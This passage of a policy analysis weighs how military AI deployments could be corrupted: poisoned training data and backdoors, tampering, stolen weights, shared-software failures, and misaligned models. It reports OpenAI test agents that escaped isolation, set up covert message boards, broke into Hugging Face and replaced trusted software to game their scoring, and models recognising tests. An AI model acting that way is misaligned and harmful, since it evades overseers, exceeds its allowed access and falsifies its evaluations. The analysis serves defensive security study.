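Kahn also worries about the period just after a switch. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who have used one for months learn which answers to check. With a new model, they may keep looking for Claude's errors and miss the replacement's. An ordinary update can cause the same problem on a smaller scale, particularly if nobody tells users that the model has changed.

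### How far a faulty update spreads

The calculation below shows how much the speed of a release matters. Its numbers are illustrative, except for the 1.7 million users. That is the department's figure for people who have used GenAI.mil, as reported in MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

Suppose the operator sends a faulty update to all 1.7 million users, spreading it evenly over 24 hours, and stops after six hours when someone notices the fault. By then, a quarter of the users, or 425,000, have received it. If the operator had first tried the update on 1% of users and caught the fault there, only 17,000 would have received it.

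Only about half a million people seem to use generative AI in the department every day. If they are spread evenly across the release, about 125,000 of them would work with the faulty version in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

Both results depend on somebody noticing the fault. If that takes two days, a 24-hour release gives no protection, because everyone already has the update. Rare faults are also hard to find in a small trial. Suppose those 5,000 users each send ten requests a day and the fault spoils three answers in 10,000. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 to affect about that share of traffic. The trial would produce about 15 bad answers a day, each seen by a different person who might take it for an ordinary mistake. The operator would need to run the trial longer or test directly for the kind of fault it is worried about.

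Releasing an urgent fix quickly can greatly reduce users' exposure to a flaw. Suppose all 1.7 million people are using a model with a dangerous flaw, and the operator has a fix. If the operator releases it immediately and evenly over one day, the average user waits half a day, for a total of 0.85 million user-days of exposure. Reviewing the fix for 30 days first would add 51 million user-days, 60 times the exposure during the release itself.

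A sensible middle course is to try the fix on 1% of users for one day before the full release. This adds only about 1.7 million user-days and would still catch an obvious fault in the fix. It works for a prompt edit or a filter, which the operator can test quickly. New weights can go wrong in more ways, so a day of testing gives much less assurance. In that case, it may be better to block the dangerous behavior with a filter while reviewers examine the new model properly.

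In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its protection software in a fast central release. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million devices had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. If CrowdStrike had spread the release evenly over 24 hours, stopping it after 78 minutes would have limited it to about 5% of the intended computers.

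CrowdStrike's customers already had a form of version pinning that let them keep the main program one or two versions behind the newest. This setting did not cover the small, frequent files that defined which attacks the program looked for, and the faulty file was one of those. The company's automatic check had passed it because of a bug. CrowdStrike then promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over when they arrived. A military office leaves a similar gap if it pins a model's weights but lets the operator change filters and prompts at any time.

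A faulty update to a hosted model is easier to reverse than CrowdStrike's was. Many of the crashed computers could not download a fix, so people had to repair them one by one. The operator of a hosted model can restore the old version centrally, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. But it can't take back the answers people have already read, and a bad paragraph in a supply report is much harder to notice than a crashed computer. With delivered models, somebody has to restore the old version at every installation, much as people had to repair the CrowdStrike computers. However, separate installation dates make it less likely that every installation receives the fault at once.

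### What waiting costs

In Hegseth's strategy, the Department of War accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The calculation above supports this general position for a tested fix to a serious flaw that people are already exposed to. It gives much less support to rushing out a model that is only somewhat better than the last, since waiting another two weeks rarely does much harm and may reveal a fault in the new model.

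Delaying an update does become riskier over time. When researchers or attackers find a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the vendor can train a new classifier, as Anthropic did before Fable 5 returned in July 2026. A sealed copy remains vulnerable to the same method until the contractor adds a filter or installs new weights. The surrounding software also becomes outdated, and a site that postpones model updates may postpone security patches too.

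Connected documents can give an old model new facts, but they don't improve its reasoning about them. If the official tool falls far enough behind those users can buy for themselves, some users will switch to their own.

Open weights add another delay because the best open models usually trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in late 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. That estimate compares the newest models of each type, so an office that keeps the same open model for a year will fall much further behind. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so a Pentagon office that may use only American or allied models probably faces a wider gap than Epoch's average.

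A lag of a few months hardly matters for summarizing reports or filling in travel forms, but it could matter a great deal in cyber defense, because an attacker with a newer model might find weaknesses that the defender's older one misses.

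## Where could an attacker compromise the model, and how many users would be affected?

An attacker can corrupt a model at any stage from the collection of its training text to the display of an answer on an officer's screen. Tampering before release affects everyone who uses the model, under all four arrangements, while a break-in at one site's servers affects only the people who depend on that site.

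The table follows a model through these stages. Administrator accounts come last because they can open several of the earlier ones.

| Point of attack | Which arrangements share it? | Users within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All four | Everyone who uses the model, military or civilian |
| Training code | All four | Everyone who uses the model |
| Weights in storage | All four share the developer's original; each operator also has its own copies | Everyone, if the attacker alters the original before release; otherwise the users of one copy |
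| Transfer | Any arrangement in which the weights leave the developer | Every site that installs the altered file |
| Serving software | Each operator runs its own, though many may run the same program | One operator's users, or more if a flaw is common to all |
| Administrator accounts | Each operator has its own | Everyone on the systems those accounts control |

The last column gives an upper limit on the number of users affected, because an attacker may want to deceive only a few officers, and people who never enter a backdoor's trigger will see nothing wrong.

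### Poisoned training data

Vendors train language models on enormous amounts of public text, and anyone can publish text on the web. An attacker could poison a model by planting documents that teach it something harmful. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share would be an unrealistic number of documents, so the model's size seemed to offer some protection.

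Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, at least for simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights file), and the larger ones received proportionally more text. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to teach it the harmless behavior of writing gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaving normally otherwise.

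The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The team also tested fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that shapes how a model responds to requests. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one, so a buyer who ran only those tests would have missed the backdoor.

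The fine-tuning result matters for the Pentagon's reported plan to have companies train models on classified data. A defense office could not count on a large number of genuine reports to offset a few hundred planted ones. The experiments did not address whether an adversary could get that many into the training data.

The study has limits. Models with 13 billion parameters are small by 2026 standards. Gibberish is also an easy behavior to teach and to spot, and Anthropic cautions that earlier work found it harder to make a model write flawed code or drop its safeguards. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives vendors' later safety training. In one smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

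Getting the documents into the training set may be the harder part for an attacker. Anthropic points out that anyone who could guarantee that one web page was included could add more poisoned text by making the page longer. The vendor also acts after the attacker, so it can inspect both its data and the finished model.

However, reliably detecting such material is still an open research problem, according to Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable states. They want companies to isolate outside data until both software and people have checked it, but concede that today's best methods would not stop a sophisticated adversary.

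Vendors therefore can't rely on the size of their training data for protection. There is much less evidence that an outsider could give a finished military model a subtle bias, such as underrating one kind of threat report.

An air gap does not stop a backdoor that is already in the weights when they arrive. It may not keep out the trigger either, because the trigger only has to appear in text that the model processes, and an intelligence system is built to process text written by adversaries.

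### Tampering inside the vendor

Someone who can edit the vendor's training code could change which answers the training rewards, or add their own examples directly, without planting web pages for the model to train on. OpenAI made an honest mistake in choosing training signals for GPT-4o, and the flattering version that resulted showed how far the effects of such a choice can spread.

Customers would receive the altered model through the normal channel, with the vendor's assurances. In 2020, customers of SolarWinds, an American software company, installed an official update to its network management program. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in the update.

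The usual yardstick for a vendor's security comes from RAND (2024), an American research organization, in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort |
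| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups |
| 5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states |

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the Pentagon's best-known AI suppliers, seem to fall short of the security a military would want. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that both were at or just below level 3. The claim rests on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is right, neither company can expect to stop a routine operation by a leading state-backed group, let alone a top-priority one. No hosting arrangement would remove that weakness, because the developer keeps the original weights and the code that produced them.

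However, RAND wrote its levels for theft and excluded tampering and poisoning. A company may be better at stopping thieves from reading a file than at stopping saboteurs from changing one, or the reverse. A level 3 rating is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a company guards against sabotage.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues fills part of this gap by also covering the integrity of models, meaning that nobody has altered them. It calls for keeping the weights on an air-gapped network, inside enclosures where only tested and signed code may run, and for requiring two people to authorize critical operations. The two-person rule would prevent a lone rogue employee from tampering with the weights the way someone at xAI tampered with Grok's system prompt. The draft aims to make this level of protection possible by 2028 or 2029, and today's military suppliers have not reached it.

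### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights doesn't change the answers users get, but the theft can still hurt military users later. The thief can run the copy privately and try thousands of inputs until some produce wrong answers, and those inputs would probably work on the original too. If the vendor had trained the model on classified reports, the thief might also extract some of the reports' contents.

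Every additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another chance to steal them. One of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists is to find an extra copy with weaker protection. A company may guard its main store well and still lose the model through a forgotten copy on a research server. RAND therefore treats keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems as essential from security level 2 upward.

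Government-held weights and delivered models go against that advice because each new site gets its own copy, and a thief needs only one. If ten sites each have a 3% chance per year of having their copy stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen in a given year is about 26%. A hosted service also stores the weights on many servers, but one security team can apply the same rules to all of them.

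Whether a government site is easier to compromise than a vendor's depends on the site. A classified network already has some of the protections RAND calls for at level 5, including complete isolation and the same protection as Top Secret material. RAND also doubts that off-the-shelf tools can defend any internet-connected system against a determined state, which counts against hosted services. But it also lists digital attacks that can reach air-gapped networks, and its examples of serious breaches include those of US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program.

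Attackers can imitate a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, they send a hosted model huge numbers of requests and train their own model to imitate the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cyber defense agency, accused six China-based AI companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. An imitation is less useful than the real weights for rehearsing attacks, because it may not share all the original's weaknesses. Moving a military copy to a sealed network would not have stopped the companies from querying the commercial versions.

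Attackers also don't always need the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same method to the techniques behind AI systems and finds 44 ways to steal them. Some of these techniques can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

An attacker does not need to steal open weights, because the developer has already published them. Anyone can study the model for weaknesses from the day it is released, and a military that uses it has to assume that its adversaries are doing so. The military still has to protect its own copy from tampering.

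### Transfer and serving software

An attacker who can't get into the vendor's systems may be able to swap the model file on its way to the customer. Even a vendor-hosted model is transferred if a cloud company such as Amazon runs it for the vendor, and an open model usually comes from a public download site. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the largest such site, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. A digital signature can reveal that a file was swapped, but it can't show that the original hadn't already been tampered with.

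The number of sites that get the wrong model depends on where the attacker replaces the file. Replacing it on a disk bound for one base affects only that base, but replacing it at the point where all the sites collect their updates affects every site.

An attacker could also compromise the serving software, which can degrade answers while the weights stay intact, as faults at Anthropic did in 2025. An attacker who controlled this software could degrade answers deliberately, and only for certain users or subjects. Anyone who later checked the weights file would find nothing wrong with it.

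RAND lists two ways an attacker could get in: exploiting flaws in the software that runs AI models, and sending requests written to make that software execute the attacker's commands. In 2024, its experts agreed that nobody could say with confidence how practical these attacks were. AI systems have since become much better at finding flaws in software.

A government that holds the weights has to patch such a flaw at every site, and people miss patches even on connected machines. RAND notes that the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw on an employee's home computer, though a patch had been available for more than two years.

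Separate sites will probably also choose the same few programs to serve the model. If they do, one newly discovered flaw exposes all the sites at once to an attacker who can reach each one, however far apart they are.

### Two failures in Microsoft's cloud

Administrators and engineers can access almost everything on a hosted service, and so can anyone who obtains their privileges. Two cases at Microsoft show how this can affect a government customer. Neither involved an AI model, but Microsoft now hosts OpenAI's models for the US government.

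The first was the theft of a signing key. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key, and its servers let in anyone with a properly signed pass. Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with China, had stolen a 2016 signing key meant for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked the passes, the key also worked for organizations' accounts. In the summer of 2023 it could open "essentially any Exchange Online account", according to the government's Cyber Safety Review Board, quoted in Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024). When the board reported the following spring, Microsoft still did not know how the group had taken the key.

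The group used only a tiny part of this access. It got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558*. They included the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group chose people who mattered, and a spy would probably use a corrupted military chatbot the same way. Targeting fewer accounts also makes discovery less likely.

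The hackers used the stolen key to pose as users and read their mail. A similar theft from an AI service would expose officers' questions and the documents they had attached. An attacker would usually need administrator access to change the model's answers.

The second case involved people Microsoft had given access to. In July 2025, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that for nearly a decade Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain sensitive Defense Department systems. Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", relayed the engineers' repairs to the systems. The escorts often lacked the technical knowledge to judge what the engineers were asking them to do, so a harmful command could have looked like routine maintenance.

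Microsoft said it had told the government about the arrangement, but the security plan it gave the Defense Department did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China, according to ProPublica, which obtained a copy. Within days of the first article, the company promised to stop using China-based engineers for the department's cloud, as Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025) reported. In September, the department banned the practice for all its cloud vendors and told them to record the maintenance that other foreign engineers do.

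ProPublica showed that the systems were exposed but did not show that anyone had exploited them. The case is still troubling for a government that relies on a hosted model, because the department had authorized these systems for years and learned of the danger from journalists. If the department had held the weights itself, Microsoft's engineers would not have had access to the model. But the department would also have needed enough skilled engineers of its own, and the escorts could not do their job properly because such engineers were in short supply.

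### Counting the users

In an invented example, a military can give 1.7 million people a model in one of two ways. It can use a single hosted service, which has a 1% chance per year of a compromise that affects everyone. Or it can use ten separate sites that serve 170,000 people each and have a 3% chance per year of being compromised at each site, because ten small teams are unlikely to match the security of one large provider.

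The expected number of users affected per year is the average over many years. For the hosted service, it is 1% of 1.7 million, or 17,000. For each of the ten sites, it is 3% of 170,000, or 5,100, for a total of 51,000, so the hosted service is three times safer by this measure.

The number of sites has no effect on that result. Ten sites with a 1% risk each would also average 17,000, and so would a hundred smaller ones. Splitting users across sites does change how the damage is spread. With ten sites at 3%, there is about a 26% chance that at least one is compromised in a given year, but practically no chance that all ten are compromised independently in the same year. The hosted service has a 1% chance each year of a compromise that affects every user.

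A military might reasonably accept the higher average. It can work around one compromised site in ten, and staff at the other nine may notice that something is wrong. If everyone uses the same corrupted model, they have no sound model to compare it with.

The ten sites still depend on the vendor, however. If there is also a 0.5% yearly risk that somebody tampers with the model before release, which would affect every user under either arrangement, the chance of every user being affected in a year is about 1.5% for the hosted service and 0.5% for the separate sites. The separate sites still have the lower risk, but adding more of them would not bring it below 0.5%.

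Governments can easily lose this advantage. Suppose all ten sites collect their updates from one central weight store, and an attacker has a 1% chance per year of corrupting it. The risk that every user is affected rises to about 1.5%, the same as for the hosted service, and the sites still have the higher average. If one group of administrators also holds accounts at all ten sites, and there is another 1% risk that an attacker takes over those accounts, the risk to every user rises to about 2.5%.

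| Arrangement | Average number of users affected per year | Chance of losing everyone in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | 17,000 | 1% |
| Ten separate sites | 51,000 | Almost none |
| Hosted service, with upstream tampering | About 25,000 | 1.5% |
| Ten sites, with upstream tampering | About 59,000 | 0.5% |
| The same ten sites with one weight store | About 76,000 | 1.5% |
| The same ten sites with one weight store and shared administrators | About 92,000 | 2.5% |

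Keeping the weights in few places, as RAND advises, makes them harder to steal, but a central store also creates a single point of compromise. One way to get most of the protection against both risks is to keep the central store but have each site test new versions separately and install them on different dates. The first site to find a problem can then warn the others, provided that testing can detect it.

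Shared software erodes the advantage in a less visible way. Suppose half of each site's 3% risk comes from a flaw in a serving program that all ten sites use, and an attacker who finds the flaw exploits it everywhere. The average hardly changes, but the chance of losing everyone rises from 0.5% to about 2%, even without a central store. This is a common-cause failure, and an organization chart showing ten independent sites would not reveal it.

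Nobody knows the true probabilities, and the example understates the risk to the hosted service. A system with 1.7 million military users is a much more valuable target than a single base, so states will spend more on attacking it. If that raised its yearly risk from 1% to 3%, the average number of users affected would match that of the ten sites, and the chance of all users being affected would be far higher. The example also counts every affected user equally, though half a dozen targeting analysts on a small classified system may matter more than 100,000 people who use a chatbot for travel forms.

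### Do several vendors help?

The Pentagon's policy of buying from several vendors also offers some protection against attackers, though less than the number of vendors suggests.

Suppose three hosted services each serve a third of the 1.7 million users, and each has an independent 1% risk of compromise per year. The average number of users affected per year stays at 17,000. The chance that at least one service is compromised triples to about 3%, but the chance that all three are compromised in the same year drops to one in a million. Using three vendors therefore has much the same effect as using three sites, because compromises happen more often but each affects fewer people.

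That assumes each person uses only one of the three. On GenAI.mil, everyone can open all the chatbots. If everyone did so regularly, about 50,000 people a year on average would come across a corrupted model, almost as many as with the ten sites. They would have two sound models to check it against, but only if they asked more than one model the same question, and few people will do that for a routine summary. Sound models also disagree often enough that one odd answer would not look like an attack.

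The three vendors are not fully separate either. GenAI.mil's users reach all the chatbots through one portal, so an attacker who controlled its administrator accounts might affect every model at once. Vendors also share clouds. Both Microsoft and Amazon host OpenAI's models for the government. Most vendors collect text from the same public web, so one batch of poisoned pages could end up in several models. The finding that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor makes this more plausible. However, each vendor filters its text differently and adds its own safety training, so a backdoor might survive in one model but not another. If all these shared weaknesses together carried a yearly risk of 0.5%, the chance of an attack affecting every user would again be at least 0.5% a year, whether the Pentagon had three vendors or eight.

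Each extra vendor that handles controlled documents also makes a leak more likely. Each has its own administrators, contractors and signing keys, and a spy needs to compromise only the least secure vendor. A department therefore has to weigh the risk of leaks against the protection that more vendors give against corrupted answers.

Having several vendors helps most after an attack. If the department discovers that one model has a backdoor, it can switch that model off and move users to another the same day. It had no such quick replacement for Claude on classified networks in early 2026. Chat users can change models with a click, but an application built around one model needs a second one that its developers have already tested, and keeping that spare ready costs money every year, even if no attack occurs.

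## What if the model itself is misaligned?

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The harmful behavior comes from the model's training, so it can occur without anyone breaking in or tampering with the weights. No public report describes a misaligned model exploiting a military deployment. The concern rests on an argument about how armed forces use these models, and on what similar models have done elsewhere.

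### Why many copies might fail together

The argument has four steps:

1. Many commands rely on the same model.
2. All copies of a model share the same dispositions, meaning tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain situations.
3. A situation that sets off harmful behavior in one copy will therefore tend to set it off in the others.
4. A war would put many commands into similar, unfamiliar situations at once, so their models could fail together when the commands need them most.

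Step 1 was true of the Pentagon's classified work until early 2026, if Emil Michael was right that this work relied solely on Claude. It is less true now because the department has several suppliers, although one chatbot can still end up doing most of the work if people prefer it.

Step 2 follows from how the models work. Copies of a model have identical weights and differ only in their instructions, their tools, the text they receive and the randomness in choosing each fragment of an answer. A flaw in one copy is therefore stronger evidence about the other copies than a flaw in one officer's judgment is about other officers, who all had different upbringings.

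Because of those differences, step 3 tends to hold but does not always hold. A logistics office and an intelligence cell give the same model very different text, so a situation that arises in one may never arise in the other.

Step 4 has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has observed thousands of military models operating in a major war. In the milder version, the models face conditions that their training never covered. In the more alarming version, a misaligned model behaves well until a crisis gives it a good chance of achieving its goals. There is no public evidence of a military model doing this.

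Shared dispositions also help the defenders, because a flaw found in one office's copy is a reason to suspect every copy. Suppose 100 commands run into the same flaw, and each has a 10% chance of recognizing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one recognizes it is above 99.99%. But a command that recognizes the flaw also has to persuade the others before they act on the model's advice, and it may not have time.

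### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on shared dispositions comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site where many people download open models. To measure how well its models could attack software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (programs in which a model works by itself over many steps). It meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organization that tests AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

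The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, according to OpenAI's technical report. Many agents seem to have been stuck on impossible tasks and looked for another way to get a passing score. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring worked.

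Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published software was clean. One agent drafted a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it never reached a release.

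Hugging Face published that finding on July 16, while it was still assessing the damage, and OpenAI's report six weeks later did not contradict it. An armed force that downloaded an open model that week therefore has no known reason to distrust the file. However, the agents had found 14 users' credentials with permission to write to the site. They could probably have changed some of those users' files, and may have left them alone only because changing them would not have helped with the test.

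The agents behaved similarly. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran the same unreleased research model, and the rest ran a version of OpenAI's publicly sold GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity filters switched off. GenAI.mil was due to get GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in that series, but nothing public suggests that Terra took part. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR describes one that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

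Some of the similarity between the agents arose without contact between them. Two agents set up message boards about five hours apart, the second without knowing of the first. Two others each came up with the idea of a personal mailbox, and METR believes the second did not copy the first.

The 90% figure is still a poor predictor of what copies in separate commands would do, because those agents had already broken the rules by using the board and were encouraging one another. METR used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it identified 25 that had an assignment from another agent or were taking a share of the work. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in these tests ever used the board. Identical weights made similar behavior likely among copies in the same circumstances, but which copies misbehaved depended on the circumstances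 they were in.

Copies of a model in different commands would usually have no direct way to contact each other, but they might exchange messages through a document library that the commands share. OpenAI thought its agents had no way to contact each other, but they used an internal store of software packages as a message board. The risk to shared document libraries is an inference from that one case.

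OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the break-in a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested that it might be the last one we get. Both are judgments about what later models will do. The investigation did not cover whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and METR wants future investigations to establish that, as The Decoder reported.

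### Would people or other models stop it?

Military models mostly advise people, who make the decisions. A chatbot that drafts a supply report cannot break into anything, whereas OpenAI's agents had working computers and often several days. The longer OpenAI let them work on a problem, the more likely they were to join the message board. Most use of GenAI.mil is brief and has a person reading the answer, so the break-in has little bearing on it. The break-in is more relevant to the agents that officials hope to connect to other military software.

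Human approval only helps if the person can recognize a bad recommendation, and OpenAI's own staff had trouble with this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the agents in the cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity then caused an outage on July 4, but the leaders who handled it did not realize how significant the messages were, and testing resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

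These were specialists at the company that built the model, and they could look up what the agents had done. A staff officer who receives a slightly skewed threat assessment has much less information to judge it by, and may also trust the model too readily. Using a model to do the work of a large staff, as nine writers in the XVIII Airborne Corps did with an exercise order, also leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

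An armed force could have a second model check the first. METR had to do something similar because its investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. A checking model from another company would at least have been trained differently.

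Buying from several vendors limits how many commands a single flaw can affect, much as it does with an outside attack. How much this helps depends on whether different companies' models have different flaws. OpenAI says all current frontier models engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. METR also mentions reports of other companies' agents setting up improvised message boards. Models from two vendors might misbehave in similar circumstances because the companies train them in similar ways. The break-in isn't evidence either way, because both models involved were OpenAI's.

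Replacing a model with a newer one from the same vendor probably gives less protection. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI research model, from the same family as its later Astra model, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI.

### Watching the model and withdrawing it

A vendor that hosts a model can watch how it behaves across many customers and withdraw it from all of them. OpenAI had this kind of control over its research model but still took a while to stop every copy. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI linked it to its own agents. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running that family of models, but it later found one more version, which it shut down on July 29.

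Nine days is slow for a central switch-off, though much faster than the roughly seven months the Defense Department took to remove Claude. The department also had to replace Claude in software that people were using, which OpenAI did not have to do for a research model.

A hosted service can also come with safeguards that the weights lack. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task. In early experiments, running the model with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. A separate model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each case the company tried. No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's results.

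If they hold up, an armed force that takes only the weights loses a good deal of protection unless its contractor builds an equivalent. Claude Gov's safeguard, for instance, could not block anything. The developer also can't recognize a pattern on a sealed network that it has already seen among its other customers.

| Question | Vendor-hosted service | Delivered model | Government-held weights |
|---|---|---|---|
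| Who can watch for misbehavior? | The operator, across all users, as far as the contract allows | The contractor and the government | The government |
| How does the model leave service? | The operator switches it off centrally | The contractor removes each installation | The government removes each copy |
| Could the vendor's AI agents affect users later? | Yes, through any change to the weights or the surrounding software | Only through a new version that the government accepts | Only through a new version that the government installs |
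| What happens to a flaw in the weights? | The vendor can filter it at once and later replace the model | It stays until a new version arrives; the contractor can add filters | It stays until the government retrains or replaces the model |

Hugging Face's investigation gives a practical reason to keep some weights in government hands. The company first tried to analyze the attack with leading hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. The Pentagon would presumably want one from an American or allied company.

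### When the vendor's own AI writes the code

AI systems now do much of the work of building and maintaining AI services. A misaligned system could affect every customer through an ordinary update.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code going into Anthropic's systems, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's engineers now mostly direct and review the work, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

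In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If review time had stayed the same, each line would have received an eighth of the attention. Anthropic may well make up for this with automated checks, and it concedes that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. The 80% figure also covers the company's code in general, so a military customer cannot use it to determine how much of the service it receives was written by Claude.

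A misaligned model could weaken a safety filter, or the code that trains its successor, and a busy reviewer could approve the change. Nobody has publicly documented this at any vendor. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the risk of that model's actions contributing to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it has since released more capable models.

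In July, besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted piece of software in an internal store with their own version. Other people's work relied on that software, and no human had told the agents to tamper with it. By July 19, agents also had full administrator access to a group of research computers. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the substituted software, and it says the incident did not affect customers' data or its products. The agents made the substitution to pass their test, and they were in the research systems, not the ones that serve customers.

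A delivered model cannot change after the handover, so a vendor's misaligned agents would have to do their damage beforehand, in the training code or data. Each new version would give them another chance. A government that accepts two new versions a year is exposed to the vendor's development process twice a year, while users of a hosted service may be exposed to it every day. The government can also test each version, though its protection depends on how good those tests are.

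### Tests that a model can recognize

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens testing before delivery because a model that behaves differently in tests will give the buyer a false picture of how it behaves in use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al.). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written set of rules against covert actions before acting. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 scenarios, that were unlike the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% before the training to 0.4% afterward for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

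Part of this large improvement may have come from the models getting better at spotting tests, though the researchers could not say how much. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, so the researchers altered that reasoning to see whether this mattered. Models took fewer covert actions when the reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more when it did not.

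This can badly mislead a buyer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model takes harmful shortcuts in 5% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of the tasks it recognizes as tests, and that it recognizes nine tests out of ten. Testers will measure a rate of about 0.6%, less than an eighth of the true one. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around 0.6% without bringing the estimate closer to 5%.

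Armed forces have particular difficulty testing how a model would behave in a major war. They can build realistic tests of everyday paperwork from real examples, but there are too few real major wars to do the same, and an invented one may be easy for a model to recognize as a test. A model might also mistake a real crisis for an exercise.

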